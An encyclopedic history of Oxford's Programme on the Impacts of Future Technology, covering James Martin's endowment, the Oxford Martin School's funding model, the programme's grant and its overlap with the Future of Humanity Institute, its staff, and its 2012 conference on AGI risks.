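# The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology: founding, funding and ties to the Future of Humanity Institute

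## James Martin's gift, the Oxford Martin School and the Future of Humanity Institute

The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology was a research programme at the University of Oxford that studied long-range technological change and its possible effects on society. It began in 2011 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom and ran until 2015 on a grant from the university's Oxford Martin School, which funds interdisciplinary research on global problems. Bostrom also directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an older Oxford group working on humanity's long-term prospects. The programme and FHI shared an office, staff, conferences and publications. Both began with money from the same donor, the computing author James Martin.

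### James Martin and the gift of 2005

Martin (1933–2013) made his fortune by explaining computers to businesses. According to the obituary *Dr James Martin* (Williamson, 2013), he was a clerical worker's son from Leicestershire who won a scholarship to read physics at Keble College, Oxford, and joined IBM in the late 1950s. In 1977 he took a year off, wrote *The Wired Society*, a forecast of a world of networked computers, and ran seminars on new technology for executives. He earned a million dollars that year. He then left IBM and lectured to business audiences around the world for the next 25 years, writing more than a hundred books. From 1997 he lived on his own island in Bermuda.

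Martin was giving money to Oxford before 2005. Times Higher Education reported that he had earlier promised £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation, which the School later absorbed. There are two compatible accounts of where the idea for the School came from. The Los Angeles Times (2013) traced it to a lecture Martin gave in Hong Kong the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He had rewritten the talk to address the attacks, and was astonished that the first audience question was about IBM. The Independent's *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School* traced it to a meeting with John Hood in Bermuda about three years before the gift. Hood later became Oxford's vice-chancellor and acted on the idea as soon as he arrived. Martin complained that university researchers had specialised too far. He later told an interviewer, whom Williamson quotes, that there had been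 "almost no multidisciplinary research going on in universities".

The gift was $100 million. The Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*, a short biography of its founder, describes it as the largest benefaction in the university's history. Accounts differ on its value in pounds. Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, put it at £60 million, as did the Independent when the School opened. Gibbs gave the same $100 million as £71 million in March 2009, and Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* gave it as £66 million in 2010. The journalist Tom Ough puts it at more than £70 million (Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book with a chapter on FHI). None of these sources explains the difference, so the dollar figure is safer to use. Williamson also dates the gift to 2004, a year earlier than the other accounts.

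### How the School worked as a funder

The new body opened as the James Martin 21st Century School. *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, describes its first design as a hub with changeable spokes. The hub consisted of a director, a small administrative staff and around ten James Martin Fellows, researchers from inside and outside Oxford, and the spokes were research institutes on particular subjects, such as ageing or the future of the mind. Each institute had three years of funding, based on a project outline with defined objectives, except Martin's earlier institute on science and civilisation, which was to bring together the work of the others. Martin's endowment provided £3 million a year for the whole school.

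A university press officer told Guinnessy that the early School was "a virtual school in a way", without a central base. Ian Goldin, an economist and the School's founding director, recalled it as a start-up whose early tasks included finding a temporary office (Goldin (2016), in *A new chapter for the Oxford Martin School*). The researchers worked in the university's ordinary departments and faculties. The School's professor of energy materials, for instance, was in the Department of Materials, and FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy. A group like FHI therefore answered to both the School, which gave it money and a purpose, and the faculty, which had a say in whom it could appoint.

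The Oxford Martin School's ten-year report, *Ideas into Action*, lists four conditions a project had to meet to win support. The research had to be of the highest academic quality, address a problem of global scale, have an effect beyond academia, and be work that could not have happened without the School's money. Ella Adlen, who later managed the School's research portfolio, called the last of these "additionality" (Adlen (2019), in *The Oxford Martin School*). She also described the School as an internal funder that works from the bottom up, choosing among programmes proposed by Oxford's own academics rather than inventing them itself. She was describing the School in 2019, when it ran annual competitions, so the procedure may have been looser a decade earlier.

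The School meant to support its programmes only for a limited time. In the ten-year report, Goldin called it a "kickstarter" for experimental research. It provided core funding while programmes looked for other donors, and successful programmes became self-supporting institutes. By 2015 it had funded 45 teams, and outside money had more than tripled the resources available to them.

Goldin also pressed the teams to be useful, and wrote that Martin's motto was "solutions, solutions, solutions". Anders Sandberg, who joined FHI in January 2006 and wrote its closing history, recalled that as well as doing good research, a team had to be able to answer the "so what?" question of how its findings could change anything (Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). A team with an answer could expect the School's help in taking its work to policymakers anywhere in the world, and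 Sandberg counts that help among the things that kept FHI ambitious.

### The matched funding challenge

Four years after the first gift, during a financial crisis, Martin offered the School another $50 million in matching funds. The School announced the offer at an event in Oxford's Divinity School on 12 March 2009. According to the James Martin 21st Century School's *Spring Newsletter* (2009), Martin would match new donations one for one if each was at least $1 million and was made by 12 March 2010. Half of the matched funds would go to the project the donor had chosen and half to the School.

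On the plainest reading of those terms, a donor who gave $1 million to a project brought it $1.5 million in all, and the other $500,000 of Martin's money went to the School. The School's share of the full $50 million would be $25 million. It planned to use this money to seed interdisciplinary programmes of its own choosing, respond quickly to opportunities, and reach policymakers and the public.

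Martin launched the scheme during a crash and said afterwards that "people thought I was nuts", but it was fully subscribed within the year. An early pledge of nearly £1 million went to a programme on the future of cities. Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, reported on 28 April that thirty donors, including the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft, had each given at least $1 million, and that the money would pay for 19 projects. The Oxford Martin School put the total at $100 million, including Martin's half.

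Goldin explained in the James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) that Oxford academics had made more than 35 applications for matching money, and that the School had picked the 19 that best fitted its criteria. Most were new institutes or programmes, on subjects from vaccine design and tidal power to geoengineering. A few were new projects inside existing institutes, such as the one on migration. The newsletter also has an entry for FHI, but it lists no newly funded project there, and its list of programmes doesn't include one on future technology.

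Having roughly doubled in size, the School took the chance to introduce a new short name, "Oxford Martin School", over the summer of 2010. It also grouped its research under four themes and relaunched in September at the Royal Society in London, before an audience of more than 200. The Oxford Martin School's *Newsletter* (2010) for that winter lists thirty institutes and programmes, including "Future of Humanity" and a new one, "Future Technologies".

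### How FHI came out of the 2005 gift

FHI was five years old by then. Its Swedish founder, Bostrom, had studied philosophy, mathematics, physics and computational neuroscience before coming to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy as a postdoctoral fellow. Two of his interests had no obvious funder. He was active among transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans, and he had begun to write about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

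According to Ough, Bostrom had already come across Martin when a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told him that Martin planned to fund future-minded research at Oxford. Bostrom went to the university's development office, which deals with donors, and argued that the money should cover his subjects.

According to what Ough calls FHI lore, the university then seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donor dinner. Bostrom is said to have talked about existential risk and transhumanism, and one FHI veteran says Martin was "blown away". Bostrom says there was no single turning point and cannot remember which dinner happened when. Martin is dead, so the story rests on second-hand accounts. The two men did take to each other's work, and Martin put Bostrom in a documentary he produced in 2006.

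A small part of the 2005 gift founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It was enough to fund a few people for three years, the School's standard term at the time. FHI's first web page, put up before the institute had hired anyone, listed four lines of research: global catastrophic risks, the maximising of human potential, the ethics and public perception of human enhancement, and "the impacts of future technologies and human transformation". The opening question for the fourth was how radical technologies such as molecular manufacturing or artificial intelligence would influence the human future. The 2011 programme had the same subject and nearly the same title, about five years later.

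The School's other institutes took on specific problems such as infectious disease or migration, while FHI looked ahead for long-term issues that cut across them. Sandberg thinks this suited Martin, who saw the present century as a "make or break" one with many interlocking challenges. Martin took a personal interest in FHI's research and argued for the institute when he visited Oxford. Sandberg admits that his history is not unbiased, but others agree with him about Martin's role. Someone who had met Martin a few times wrote in an online notice, *James Martin's death* (2013), "Without him, there would have been no FHI."

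The School extended the first three-year grant, and FHI continued for many years after that term, until it closed in April 2024. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the School's support for FHI, while the School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. The later date may count the programme's grant, which ran out in 2015, as support for FHI.

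### FHI around 2010

In its first years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, on temporary contracts. They worked in an unattractive office block, Littlegate House, where FHI shared premises with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford group that had opened two years earlier and helped FHI develop. Bostrom tried to shield his staff from academic demands, and none of them had to teach (Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*).

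The School's grant did not cover everything that FHI wanted to do, so its members also applied for academic grants, which came with obligations. Its first big project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding and dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, with FHI covering cognitive enhancement. Sandberg says that the team produced the "deliverables" and used the rest of its time for the questions it cared about more. Some research, he writes, was there "just to pay the bills". Hiring suffered too, because academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels and candidates had to make sense to them. He also quotes an online comment by an FHI member who blamed the institute's scattered output on a lack of unrestricted funds. The member said that FHI had too few private donors, so it had to seek academic funding and do less relevant work in return.

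Even so, by Sandberg's count FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, though he allows that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than the mission. Its lasting work includes a 2008 technical roadmap for whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a human mind onto a computer, and *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. A conference that year brought together people who had been studying such risks separately.

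By 2010 the enhancement work was winding down. The ethics of enhancement still interested academics and the public, but FHI's researchers had come to think that the field would matter less over the coming years than global catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. The shift towards AI had started in 2009, when Bostrom began writing a book on existential risk in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole book, published as *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of building an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.

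Sandberg writes that FHI's members had talked about that danger for years, but that it had not been a core part of their academic research. FHI's entry in the School's summer 2010 newsletter supports his account. It covers catastrophic risks, enhancement technologies and the methods for studying both, but does not mention AI. In January 2011, FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, where attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book.

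## How the programme was approved, named and paid for

The School approved a second research group under Bostrom just as FHI was turning towards AI. On 26 August 2010, after the matched funding challenge and before its own relaunch, the School announced a "Programme on Future Technologies" to study the possible social effects of transformative technology. In the announcement, *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies* (2010), the Oxford Martin School said research would concentrate at first on the long-term future of computing, rapid technological change and existential risks, and that it expected the work to begin in the coming academic year. Bostrom would direct the programme with the computer scientist Bill Roscoe, and the physicist David Deutsch would be senior adviser. The School did not give a budget or an end date.

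The new programme was to draw on groups that the School already had, most obviously FHI. Roscoe's Institute for the Future of Computing had only just started, with matched funding, and worked on fairly practical subjects: energy-efficient algorithms, wireless sensor networks and data security. The Programme on Ethics of the New Biosciences, under Savulescu, studied what limits society should put on work such as cloning, stem cell science and genetic engineering. Of the new programme's opening subjects, existential risk came directly from FHI's agenda, computing was a subject FHI shared with Roscoe's institute, and none was specifically biological.

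### The founding date and the change of name

Most accounts date the programme to 2011. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, the School established it that year with its own funding. Sandberg also gives 2011 as the starting year. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an online chronology compiled from public sources, dates the launch to September of that year.

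That date is right for the money and the work, but the School had decided to create the programme a year earlier and was counting it as a member by the end of 2010. The Oxford Martin School's *Newsletter Winter 2010* (2010) adds one entry to the summer list, "Future Technologies" (the bioscience ethics programme had meanwhile become the Institute for Science and Ethics). So the programme had a name, a director and a place on the School's list for most of a year, but apparently did little or no research in that time. No source explains the delay. Recruitment may have contributed, since the programme was still advertising research posts in early 2012.

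By then the programme had its final name, which appears in a January 2012 job notice that Sandberg (2012), in *Oxford*, forwarded to a mailing list. Nobody seems to have recorded why the name changed. "Impacts of Future Technology" fits the original purpose better than "Future Technologies", because the School had meant from the start to study the effects of new technologies, not to develop them.

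The research subjects had also changed slightly. "The future of computing" had become "the future of computing and machine intelligence", and uncertainty in prediction and evaluation had replaced rapid technological change, while existential risk remained. The mention of machine intelligence matches FHI's turn towards AI.

The programme went by several names. Sandberg's history uses both the full title and "Future of Technology program", and in 2015 the School called it the "Future Impacts of Technology programme".

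### How the School chose it

The programme did not come out of the matched funding challenge, although the James Martin 21st Century School announced the programme and the challenge's winners within the same few months. In its summer 2010 newsletter, the School marked fifteen entries on its list as new and described four newly funded projects inside existing institutes. Those are the 19 winners, and Bostrom's programme is not among them.

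The programme also did not come from an open competition like the one the School ran soon afterwards. In May 2012 the School announced six new programmes, chosen through a £6.4 million competition among academics across the university. According to the Oxford Martin School's *A novel recipe for intellectual innovation* (2012), there were more than 330 applications. The School used much the same criteria as usual, plus one for innovative interdisciplinary research, and the winning programmes would run for three years from that autumn. One of the winning teams published the same figures in the Oxford Law Faculty's *Human Rights for Future Generations*.

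Bostrom's programme has no comparable public record. The August 2010 announcement reports an "approval" without mentioning a call for proposals, rival bids, criteria or a panel. The School may well have had a procedure and not publicised it. The money may have come from the School's own half of Martin's matching funds, part of which it meant to spend on seeding new programmes. Bostrom's programme would be a good candidate, since it was built out of three existing School groups and approved within months of the challenge closing. But this is a guess from the timing, and no source connects the programme to those funds.

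Bostrom's programme received £1.2 million, close to the average award for 2012. The six winners that year shared £6.4 million, an average of about £1.07 million each.

### What the grant was worth

That figure comes from a footnote in Sandberg's history of FHI, which is the main source for the money. Sandberg counts the programme's grant as FHI's own income, and writes that FHI "secured a second major round of funding" from the School in 2011 by way of the programme. He gives these sums:

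| Source of money | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The School, directly to FHI | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The School, through the programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, as a supplement to the programme's grant | not stated separately | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

The end date of 2014 conflicts with the School's date of 2015. The best evidence is Beckstead (2014), *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*. Ó hÉigeartaigh managed both FHI and the programme from day to day, and Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, was asking him about the institute's finances. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that more than 80% of FHI's funding came from two large projects, one running until August 2015 and the other until April 2016. He didn't name them, but the Amlin money ran from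 2013 to 2016, so the project ending in August 2015 was almost certainly the programme.

A grant from September 2011 to August 2015 would have lasted exactly four years. It would also explain Sandberg's dates, because 2012, 2013 and 2014 are the only full calendar years in that period.

How much the School paid each year depends on the programme's length. Its direct funding of FHI averaged about £186,000 a year if the £1.3 million covered all seven years from 2006 to 2012. Over three years, the programme's £1.2 million would be £400,000 a year, more than double the earlier rate. Over four years, it would be £300,000 a year, about 60% more than the earlier rate.

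The four-year reading looks better, judging by FHI's budget at the time, which Ó hÉigeartaigh put at about £700,000 for the past year. Amlin's £0.9 million, spread over the roughly three years of that collaboration, would have supplied £300,000 of this. If the programme had supplied £400,000, the two projects would have covered the entire budget, leaving no room for the private donations that Ó hÉigeartaigh also mentioned. At £300,000, the two would have covered 86% of the budget, which fits his "more than 80%" well. The comparison is rough, because spending is rarely so even from year to year and £700,000 is a round number.

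### How the programme's grant took over from FHI's

The School's direct funding of FHI ended in 2012, soon after the programme's grant began. From then until 2015, the School funded Bostrom's researchers through the programme instead.

Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that the project ending in August 2015 covered Bostrom's salary and FHI's "core processes", meaning its visitors and research associates, conferences, workshops, websites and outreach. These were running costs of the institute as a whole, and in April 2014 he had no replacement funding for them. FHI had about £100,000 in reserves and general funds, and no guaranteed grant income after April 2016.

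The Oxford Martin School sometimes described the programme as belonging to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) refers to it that way. The School later gave 2015 as the end of its support for FHI, again counting the programme as the institute's.

The School's policy was to give temporary support, and it stopped FHI's grant in 2012. But FHI's director had a second multi-year grant from the School, for the programme, at a higher annual rate, which fits a little oddly with that policy. There is no evidence that the School created the programme to get round its own rule, and the programme had a narrower subject than FHI and a partner in computing. Still, FHI kept its School money for about three years after its funding officially ended.

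FHI's funding remained insecure after the new grant. In December 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh joined a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR* (2013). He wrote that one grant had ended and FHI had failed to secure a follow-on, which left it "heavily dependent" on the insurance work to keep key researchers and core staff. The year before, FHI had used up its reserves to keep two researchers, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong. He didn't say which grant had ended. It may have been the School's direct funding, which stopped at about that time, but FHI had other grants too.

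Amlin funded research into whether errors in the few shared mathematical models of catastrophes that insurers rely on could put the whole industry at risk at once. Ó hÉigeartaigh saw advantages in the work, including academic prestige and money that no other organisation concerned with existential risk was likely to get, but acknowledged that it diverted some staff time. Sandberg later judged it "not a natural fit".

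The programme's money seems to have come with fewer restrictions. When Beckstead asked how far FHI's researchers could work on what they thought most important, Ó hÉigeartaigh named Bostrom and Daniel Dewey as two who could do so almost entirely. Bostrom's salary came from the project ending in August 2015, and Dewey, an AI safety researcher, had a private donor supporting his post in the programme. Most of the others faced fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders.

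### The programme's share of FHI's income

Sandberg divides FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 into 60% from the School, including the programme, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. His own figures support this, but there is an ambiguity about the £225,000. He describes it as a supplement to the programme's grant and then gives £760,000 as the total from private individuals, without making clear whether the second figure includes the first. Three readings are possible:

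| How to count the £225,000 | Total | School | Amlin | Private donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already inside the £760,000 | £4.16 million | 60.1% | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Extra, with the private gifts | £4.385 million | 57.0% | 20.5% | 22.5% |
| Extra, with the programme's grant | £4.385 million | 62.1% | 20.5% | 17.3% |

Each row comes to 60/20/20 when rounded to the nearest ten. The first row is the closest overall and the most natural reading of "totaling £760k", so Sandberg probably meant that one, though the percentages can't prove it.

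On that first reading, the School's £1.2 million for the programme was 29% of the total in Sandberg's tally, and just under half of what the School gave Bostrom's researchers over the decade. With the private supplement, the programme's share of the tally rises to 34%. If the £225,000 was extra, these shares fall to 27% and 32%. The programme therefore brought in between a quarter and a third of FHI's recorded income over about four of the ten years.

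The recorded tally is incomplete. The sums in the footnote produce the 60/20/20 split without any of the competitive research grants that FHI won. The tally omits the European Union money for the ENHANCE project and a Leverhulme Trust grant for work on population ethics, which FHI had recently won when Beckstead spoke to Ó hÉigeartaigh. It also omits two larger awards from 2015 that Sandberg reports in his main text: $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a US charity concerned with risks from technology, and €2 million from the European Research Council.

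Sandberg may have left out the 2015 awards because FHI spent most of that money later, but this wouldn't explain why ENHANCE, which was over by 2008, is also missing. Adding the two 2015 awards alone, at that year's exchange rates, would cut the School's share from 60% to below 40%. The 60/20/20 split is best taken as a description of FHI's main backers up to about 2015 rather than a full set of accounts.

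### Who gave the £225,000?

Sandberg does not name the private donor. The obvious candidate is Alexander Tamas, because a three-year research fellowship that the programme advertised in January 2012 carried his name. A month later the programme advertised a second post, which Sandberg (2012) also forwarded, in *New position with the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*. This was a one-year fellowship on the social and economic effects of technology, on the same pay scale but named after James Martin. If each post was named after the person who funded it, Tamas was the programme's private backer.

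Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that FHI had "one large philanthropic donation from Alexander Tamas", which paid for Dewey's fellowship until the summer of 2015. The rest of its philanthropic income came from small donations. So Tamas did fund a post in the programme, and in April 2014 he was FHI's only large private donor.

Ó hÉigeartaigh gave no figure for the gift, but he said what a researcher cost. Salary, national insurance, pension, rent and bare essentials came to about £55,000 a year, or about £77,000 with travel, conferences and a share of administrators' and supervisors' time. Three years would therefore cost between about £165,000 and £231,000. The unnamed donor's £225,000 is near the top of that range, about what one would expect for a fully supported three-year post.

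FHI had private supporters besides Tamas. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* records about ten private donations between 2008 and 2010, before the programme began, and FHI's *Thanks* (2014) acknowledges a gift of unstated size from a company, Investling Group, in October 2014. Sandberg also refers elsewhere to an "Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety", separately from the programme. This may be another name for Dewey's fellowship, or Tamas may have given more than once.

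Tamas very probably gave the £225,000, though no published source links him to that sum. The date, the purpose and the likely cost all fit, and no other known donor fits nearly as well.

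## Who directed, employed and housed the programme

In August 2010, the Oxford Martin School announced that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would direct the programme "alongside" the computer scientist Bill Roscoe. Roscoe may have been intended as an equal co-director, or just as a senior partner who would bring in people from his own Institute for the Future of Computing. By early 2012, Bostrom seems to have been running the programme alone. The job notices that Sandberg forwarded in January and February of that year describe it as "directed by Professor Nick Bostrom" and don't mention Roscoe.

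### Roscoe and Deutsch

Roscoe may have stepped back, or the joint arrangement may never have started. He already had a large job as head of Oxford's computing department, a post he held from 2003 to 2008 and again from 2009 to 2014, according to Academia Europaea's biography *Bill Roscoe*. Those terms cover most of the programme's life. His research was also fairly different from Bostrom's. He worked on computer security and on the mathematics of systems whose parts run at the same time and exchange messages.

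Neither that biography nor *Professor Bill Roscoe*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, mentions the programme. This is weak evidence, because neither mentions the Institute for the Future of Computing either, and Roscoe certainly co-directed that. The job notices are better evidence, because the programme was trying to attract computer scientists, among others, and had good reason to advertise that a well-known one was in charge. There is no announcement of his departure, so the evidence shows only that his role had disappeared from the programme's public description by January 2012.

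There is more evidence of involvement by David Deutsch, the senior adviser, who worked at Oxford's Centre for Quantum Computation. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows him at a research seminar in May 2012, where he, Bostrom and the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler discussed how to analyse the limits of technological progress. The Oxford Martin School also lists his "constructor theory", an approach to physics based on which transformations are possible or impossible, among the programme's publications. Deutsch therefore took part in the research to some extent, though there is no sign that he held a paid post.

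### Bostrom's two directorships

In these years Bostrom used the title of founding director of both FHI and the programme. It appears in CSaP's *Professor Nick Bostrom*, a profile advertising an event in February 2012; in European Forum Alpbach's *Nick Bostrom*, a speaker's biography from an Austrian conference; and in a profile by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2014 or later. The three texts are nearly identical, so they probably come from one biography that Bostrom or his office supplied, and their agreement adds little evidence. The University of Oxford's *Keyword listing for 'Future'*, a directory of experts for journalists, is worded differently but also lists two directorships for him.

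Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 and was the programme's first director, so "founding" is accurate for both. FHI was an established institute, while the programme was a fixed-term grant with a few posts attached, a difference the title could obscure by listing them together. He held both jobs as a professor in the Faculty of Philosophy.

### What the job notices show

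The two notices of early 2012 give the clearest view of how the programme fitted into the university:

| | Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship | James Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Machine superintelligence and the future of AI | Socio-economic impacts of technological change |
| Length | Three years | One year full-time or two years part-time |
| Salary per year | £29,099–£39,107 | £29,099–£39,107 |
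| Closing date | 27 February 2012 | 9 April 2012 |

The Tamas fellow would study the impacts and risks of machine intelligence, current technical developments and foundational questions, but would not build AI applications. The programme suggested computer science, mathematics or philosophy as possible backgrounds. The James Martin fellow would work on the social, economic and strategic effects of disruptive technologies, including computing, biosecurity and surveillance technology. Candidates for that post could come from almost any discipline, including economics, legal theory, game theory and risk management.

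Under the title of the post, both notices list the programme, the University of Oxford, the Faculty of Philosophy and "The Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford Martin School", in that order. The text below describes the programme as "an interdisciplinary programme within the Oxford Martin School". The faculty, the institute and the school each had a different part in the job.

The faculty employed the researchers, though the School could pay for their research. Enquiries went to an address on the faculty's email system. The two posts have consecutive reference numbers beginning with "HUM", presumably for the university's Humanities Division, which suggests that one office registered them together. As the employer, the faculty also had power over hiring and contract renewals. According to Sandberg, it froze FHI's hiring from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the contracts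 of the remaining staff.

The heading names FHI, which is harder to explain if the programme was a separate body. The simplest explanation is that the new fellows would work at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the programme's project manager, signed both notices from Suite 8, Littlegate House, on St Ebbe's Street. FHI had been in that building since its first years.

The shared address doesn't prove that the programme and FHI shared rooms, because Sandberg remembers Littlegate House as a labyrinth of small university centres and research groups. But his forwarded copy of the second notice shows that Ó hÉigeartaigh emailed it to the staff of Littlegate House and to a jobs list with FHI's initials in its name. Later descriptions of the programme's staff also place them at FHI. The institute stayed in the building until the pandemic, so the programme never had to move. The programme had its own website,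 under the name FutureTech.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh and the management of both bodies

The overlap is clearest in Ó hÉigeartaigh's jobs. He was a geneticist from Trinity College Dublin who arrived before receiving his doctorate. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the programme's academic project manager from September 2011 to April 2014. *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence profile from his later career at Cambridge, gives the same years. From September 2013 to April 2015 he was also senior academic manager of FHI "& its constituent research programmes", which he describes as a deputy director's role.

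Although these dates suggest that he moved from the programme to the institute after a few months in both, he writes elsewhere in the same CV that he acted as a deputy director of FHI from 2011. So for about two years he was helping to run FHI while his only listed Oxford post was in the programme. By his account, FHI grew from 5 to 16 full-time staff between 2011 and 2015, and its annual budget more than doubled. He had reason to present his work favourably in a CV, and other people and grants contributed to that growth, but it is hard to see how he could have done this work if the two bodies had been managed separately.

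In October 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh became executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a similar group at Cambridge that he had been helping to set up. Sandberg says he was able to work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge. He handed over his Oxford duties to a director of research and a director of operations. Both were FHI posts, which suggests that the programme had no separate management by then.

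### The researchers

Daniel Dewey got the Tamas fellowship. According to his TEDxVienna speaker biography, he had studied computer science and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University and worked as a software engineer at Google. The biography calls him a research fellow in the programme "at the Future of Humanity Institute", which suggests that the programme was part of the institute. The Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) calls him the Tamas fellow at the programme and says he "is based at" FHI. Sandberg counts him among FHI's own hires, as a technical AI safety researcher who joined in 2012. All three descriptions are consistent with Dewey holding a post in the programme and working at FHI.

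It is less certain who filled the James Martin post. The philosopher Vincent Müller and the economist Carl Frey were both connected with the programme and had similar titles.

Müller lists himself as a James Martin Research Fellow at Oxford from 2011 to 2015. He specialises in the philosophy of AI and kept a professorship at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki throughout the fellowship. He can't have been hired through the vacancy the programme advertised in February 2012, because he started before then and stayed longer than the one or two years it offered. But Sandberg calls him a key member of the FHI team and writes that he joined because of the programme.

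Frey matches the notice much better. His subject was the effect of new technology on jobs and cities, which is what the notice asked for, and the School's page on the programme puts his research first. He finished his doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in 2011 and then joined the School, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Carl-Benedikt Frey*. An author's biography in The Conversation describes him as "a James Martin Research Fellow at FHI". He also taught economic history between 2012 and 2014, so the two-year part-time option would have suited him.

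Frey probably filled the vacancy, but there is no public record of the appointment. The available records show only that he held a James Martin fellowship and did research for the programme. James Martin fellowships were common across the School, so the title doesn't prove that he got this post. He may have joined the School before February 2012 and held some other fellowship.

Sandberg was also a James Martin research fellow at FHI, according to a short biography headed *Anders Sandberg*, which lists him as a senior researcher in FHI's work with the insurer Amlin as well. The biography does not mention the programme, but the School's page on the programme includes videos of his talks on subjects such as brain-machine interfaces.

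Stuart Armstrong's position was similar. Sandberg says FHI hired him in 2011, the year the programme began, to work on AI safety. The School lists a paper of his on AI predictions under the programme, which one of his co-authors, Ó hÉigeartaigh, was managing at the time. But there is no record of Armstrong holding one of its fellowships.

The School also lists nanotechnology among the programme's fields and Drexler's book on the subject among its publications. Drexler was at the May 2012 seminar with Bostrom and Deutsch. The School's page does not give his position, so he could have been an employee, a visitor or an outside collaborator.

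### Whom the grant did not pay for

In November 2012 FHI reported that it had seven full-time researchers, more than twice the number it had employed besides Bostrom in its early years. It was paying two of them, Armstrong and Sandberg, from funds not tied to a particular project.

So the programme's grant did not pay for everyone at FHI, even in its first full year. FHI used up its reserves to keep Armstrong and Sandberg, which it would hardly have done if the grant could have covered them. Armstrong's case is stronger evidence, since he worked on AI risk, one of the programme's main subjects, and published with its manager. Evidently, a researcher could work on the programme's questions and appear on its page while another fund paid the salary.

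In turn, the programme's grant seems to have covered some of FHI's general costs. A list of the people employed on the grant would therefore be rather different from a list of those whose work the School credited to the programme.

### Two programmes or one institute?

The School treated the programme and FHI as separate members. Its winter 2010 newsletter has an entry for each, and its website later gave each a page with its own funding dates. However, three of the thirteen publications on the programme's page also appear on the School's page for FHI. One of them is *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom had begun before the School approved the programme.

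Sandberg, an insider, treats the programme as part of FHI. He calls it "another project" in a passage about FHI's growing work on AI, and describes its grant as a second major round of FHI funding. He was writing after FHI had closed and might naturally have wanted to claim a successful programme for the institute. But Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed both bodies, also counted it among FHI's "constituent research programmes" in a CV written within a year or so of the grant's end.

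The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to different things. The School was counting what it had approved and funded, and by that measure the programme was separate, with its own grant, director's title and end date. Sandberg was thinking of the people he worked with, who shared a director, manager and building with everyone else at FHI. His description is the better guide to how the programme ran day to day. It fits Frey least well, because Frey's research on employment was closer to ordinary economics than to FHI's usual subjects, and he later founded a separate School programme on the future of work.

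Dewey's view was close to Sandberg's. In January 2015, while he still held the Tamas fellowship, he told the Oxford Martin School that FHI and its supporters had been pushing for research on the long-term effects of AI through Bostrom's book, the programme, the fellowship and "FHI's core research programme".

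## What the programme produced and where its work went

The programme's best-known outputs are a conference on the risks of advanced AI, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a study of how many jobs computers could take over. Oxford sources differ on which body to credit for each.

### The conference of December 2012

The conference on the Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence met at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks. The event ran jointly with AGI-12, the fifth annual meeting of researchers who hoped to build such systems. About 150 people attended the main meeting, and most also came to the sessions on risk.

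According to the call for papers, reproduced in Conscious Robots' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), FHI was organising the conference "through its" programme on future technology. The call lists five organisers (Armstrong, Bostrom, Müller, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg) under the names of the programme and the School, not FHI. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), an entry in a calendar for philosophers, has the same "through its" wording but lists the philosophy department and the programme as the host. The Oxford Martin School's event page, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), names the programme and FHI as joint organisers.

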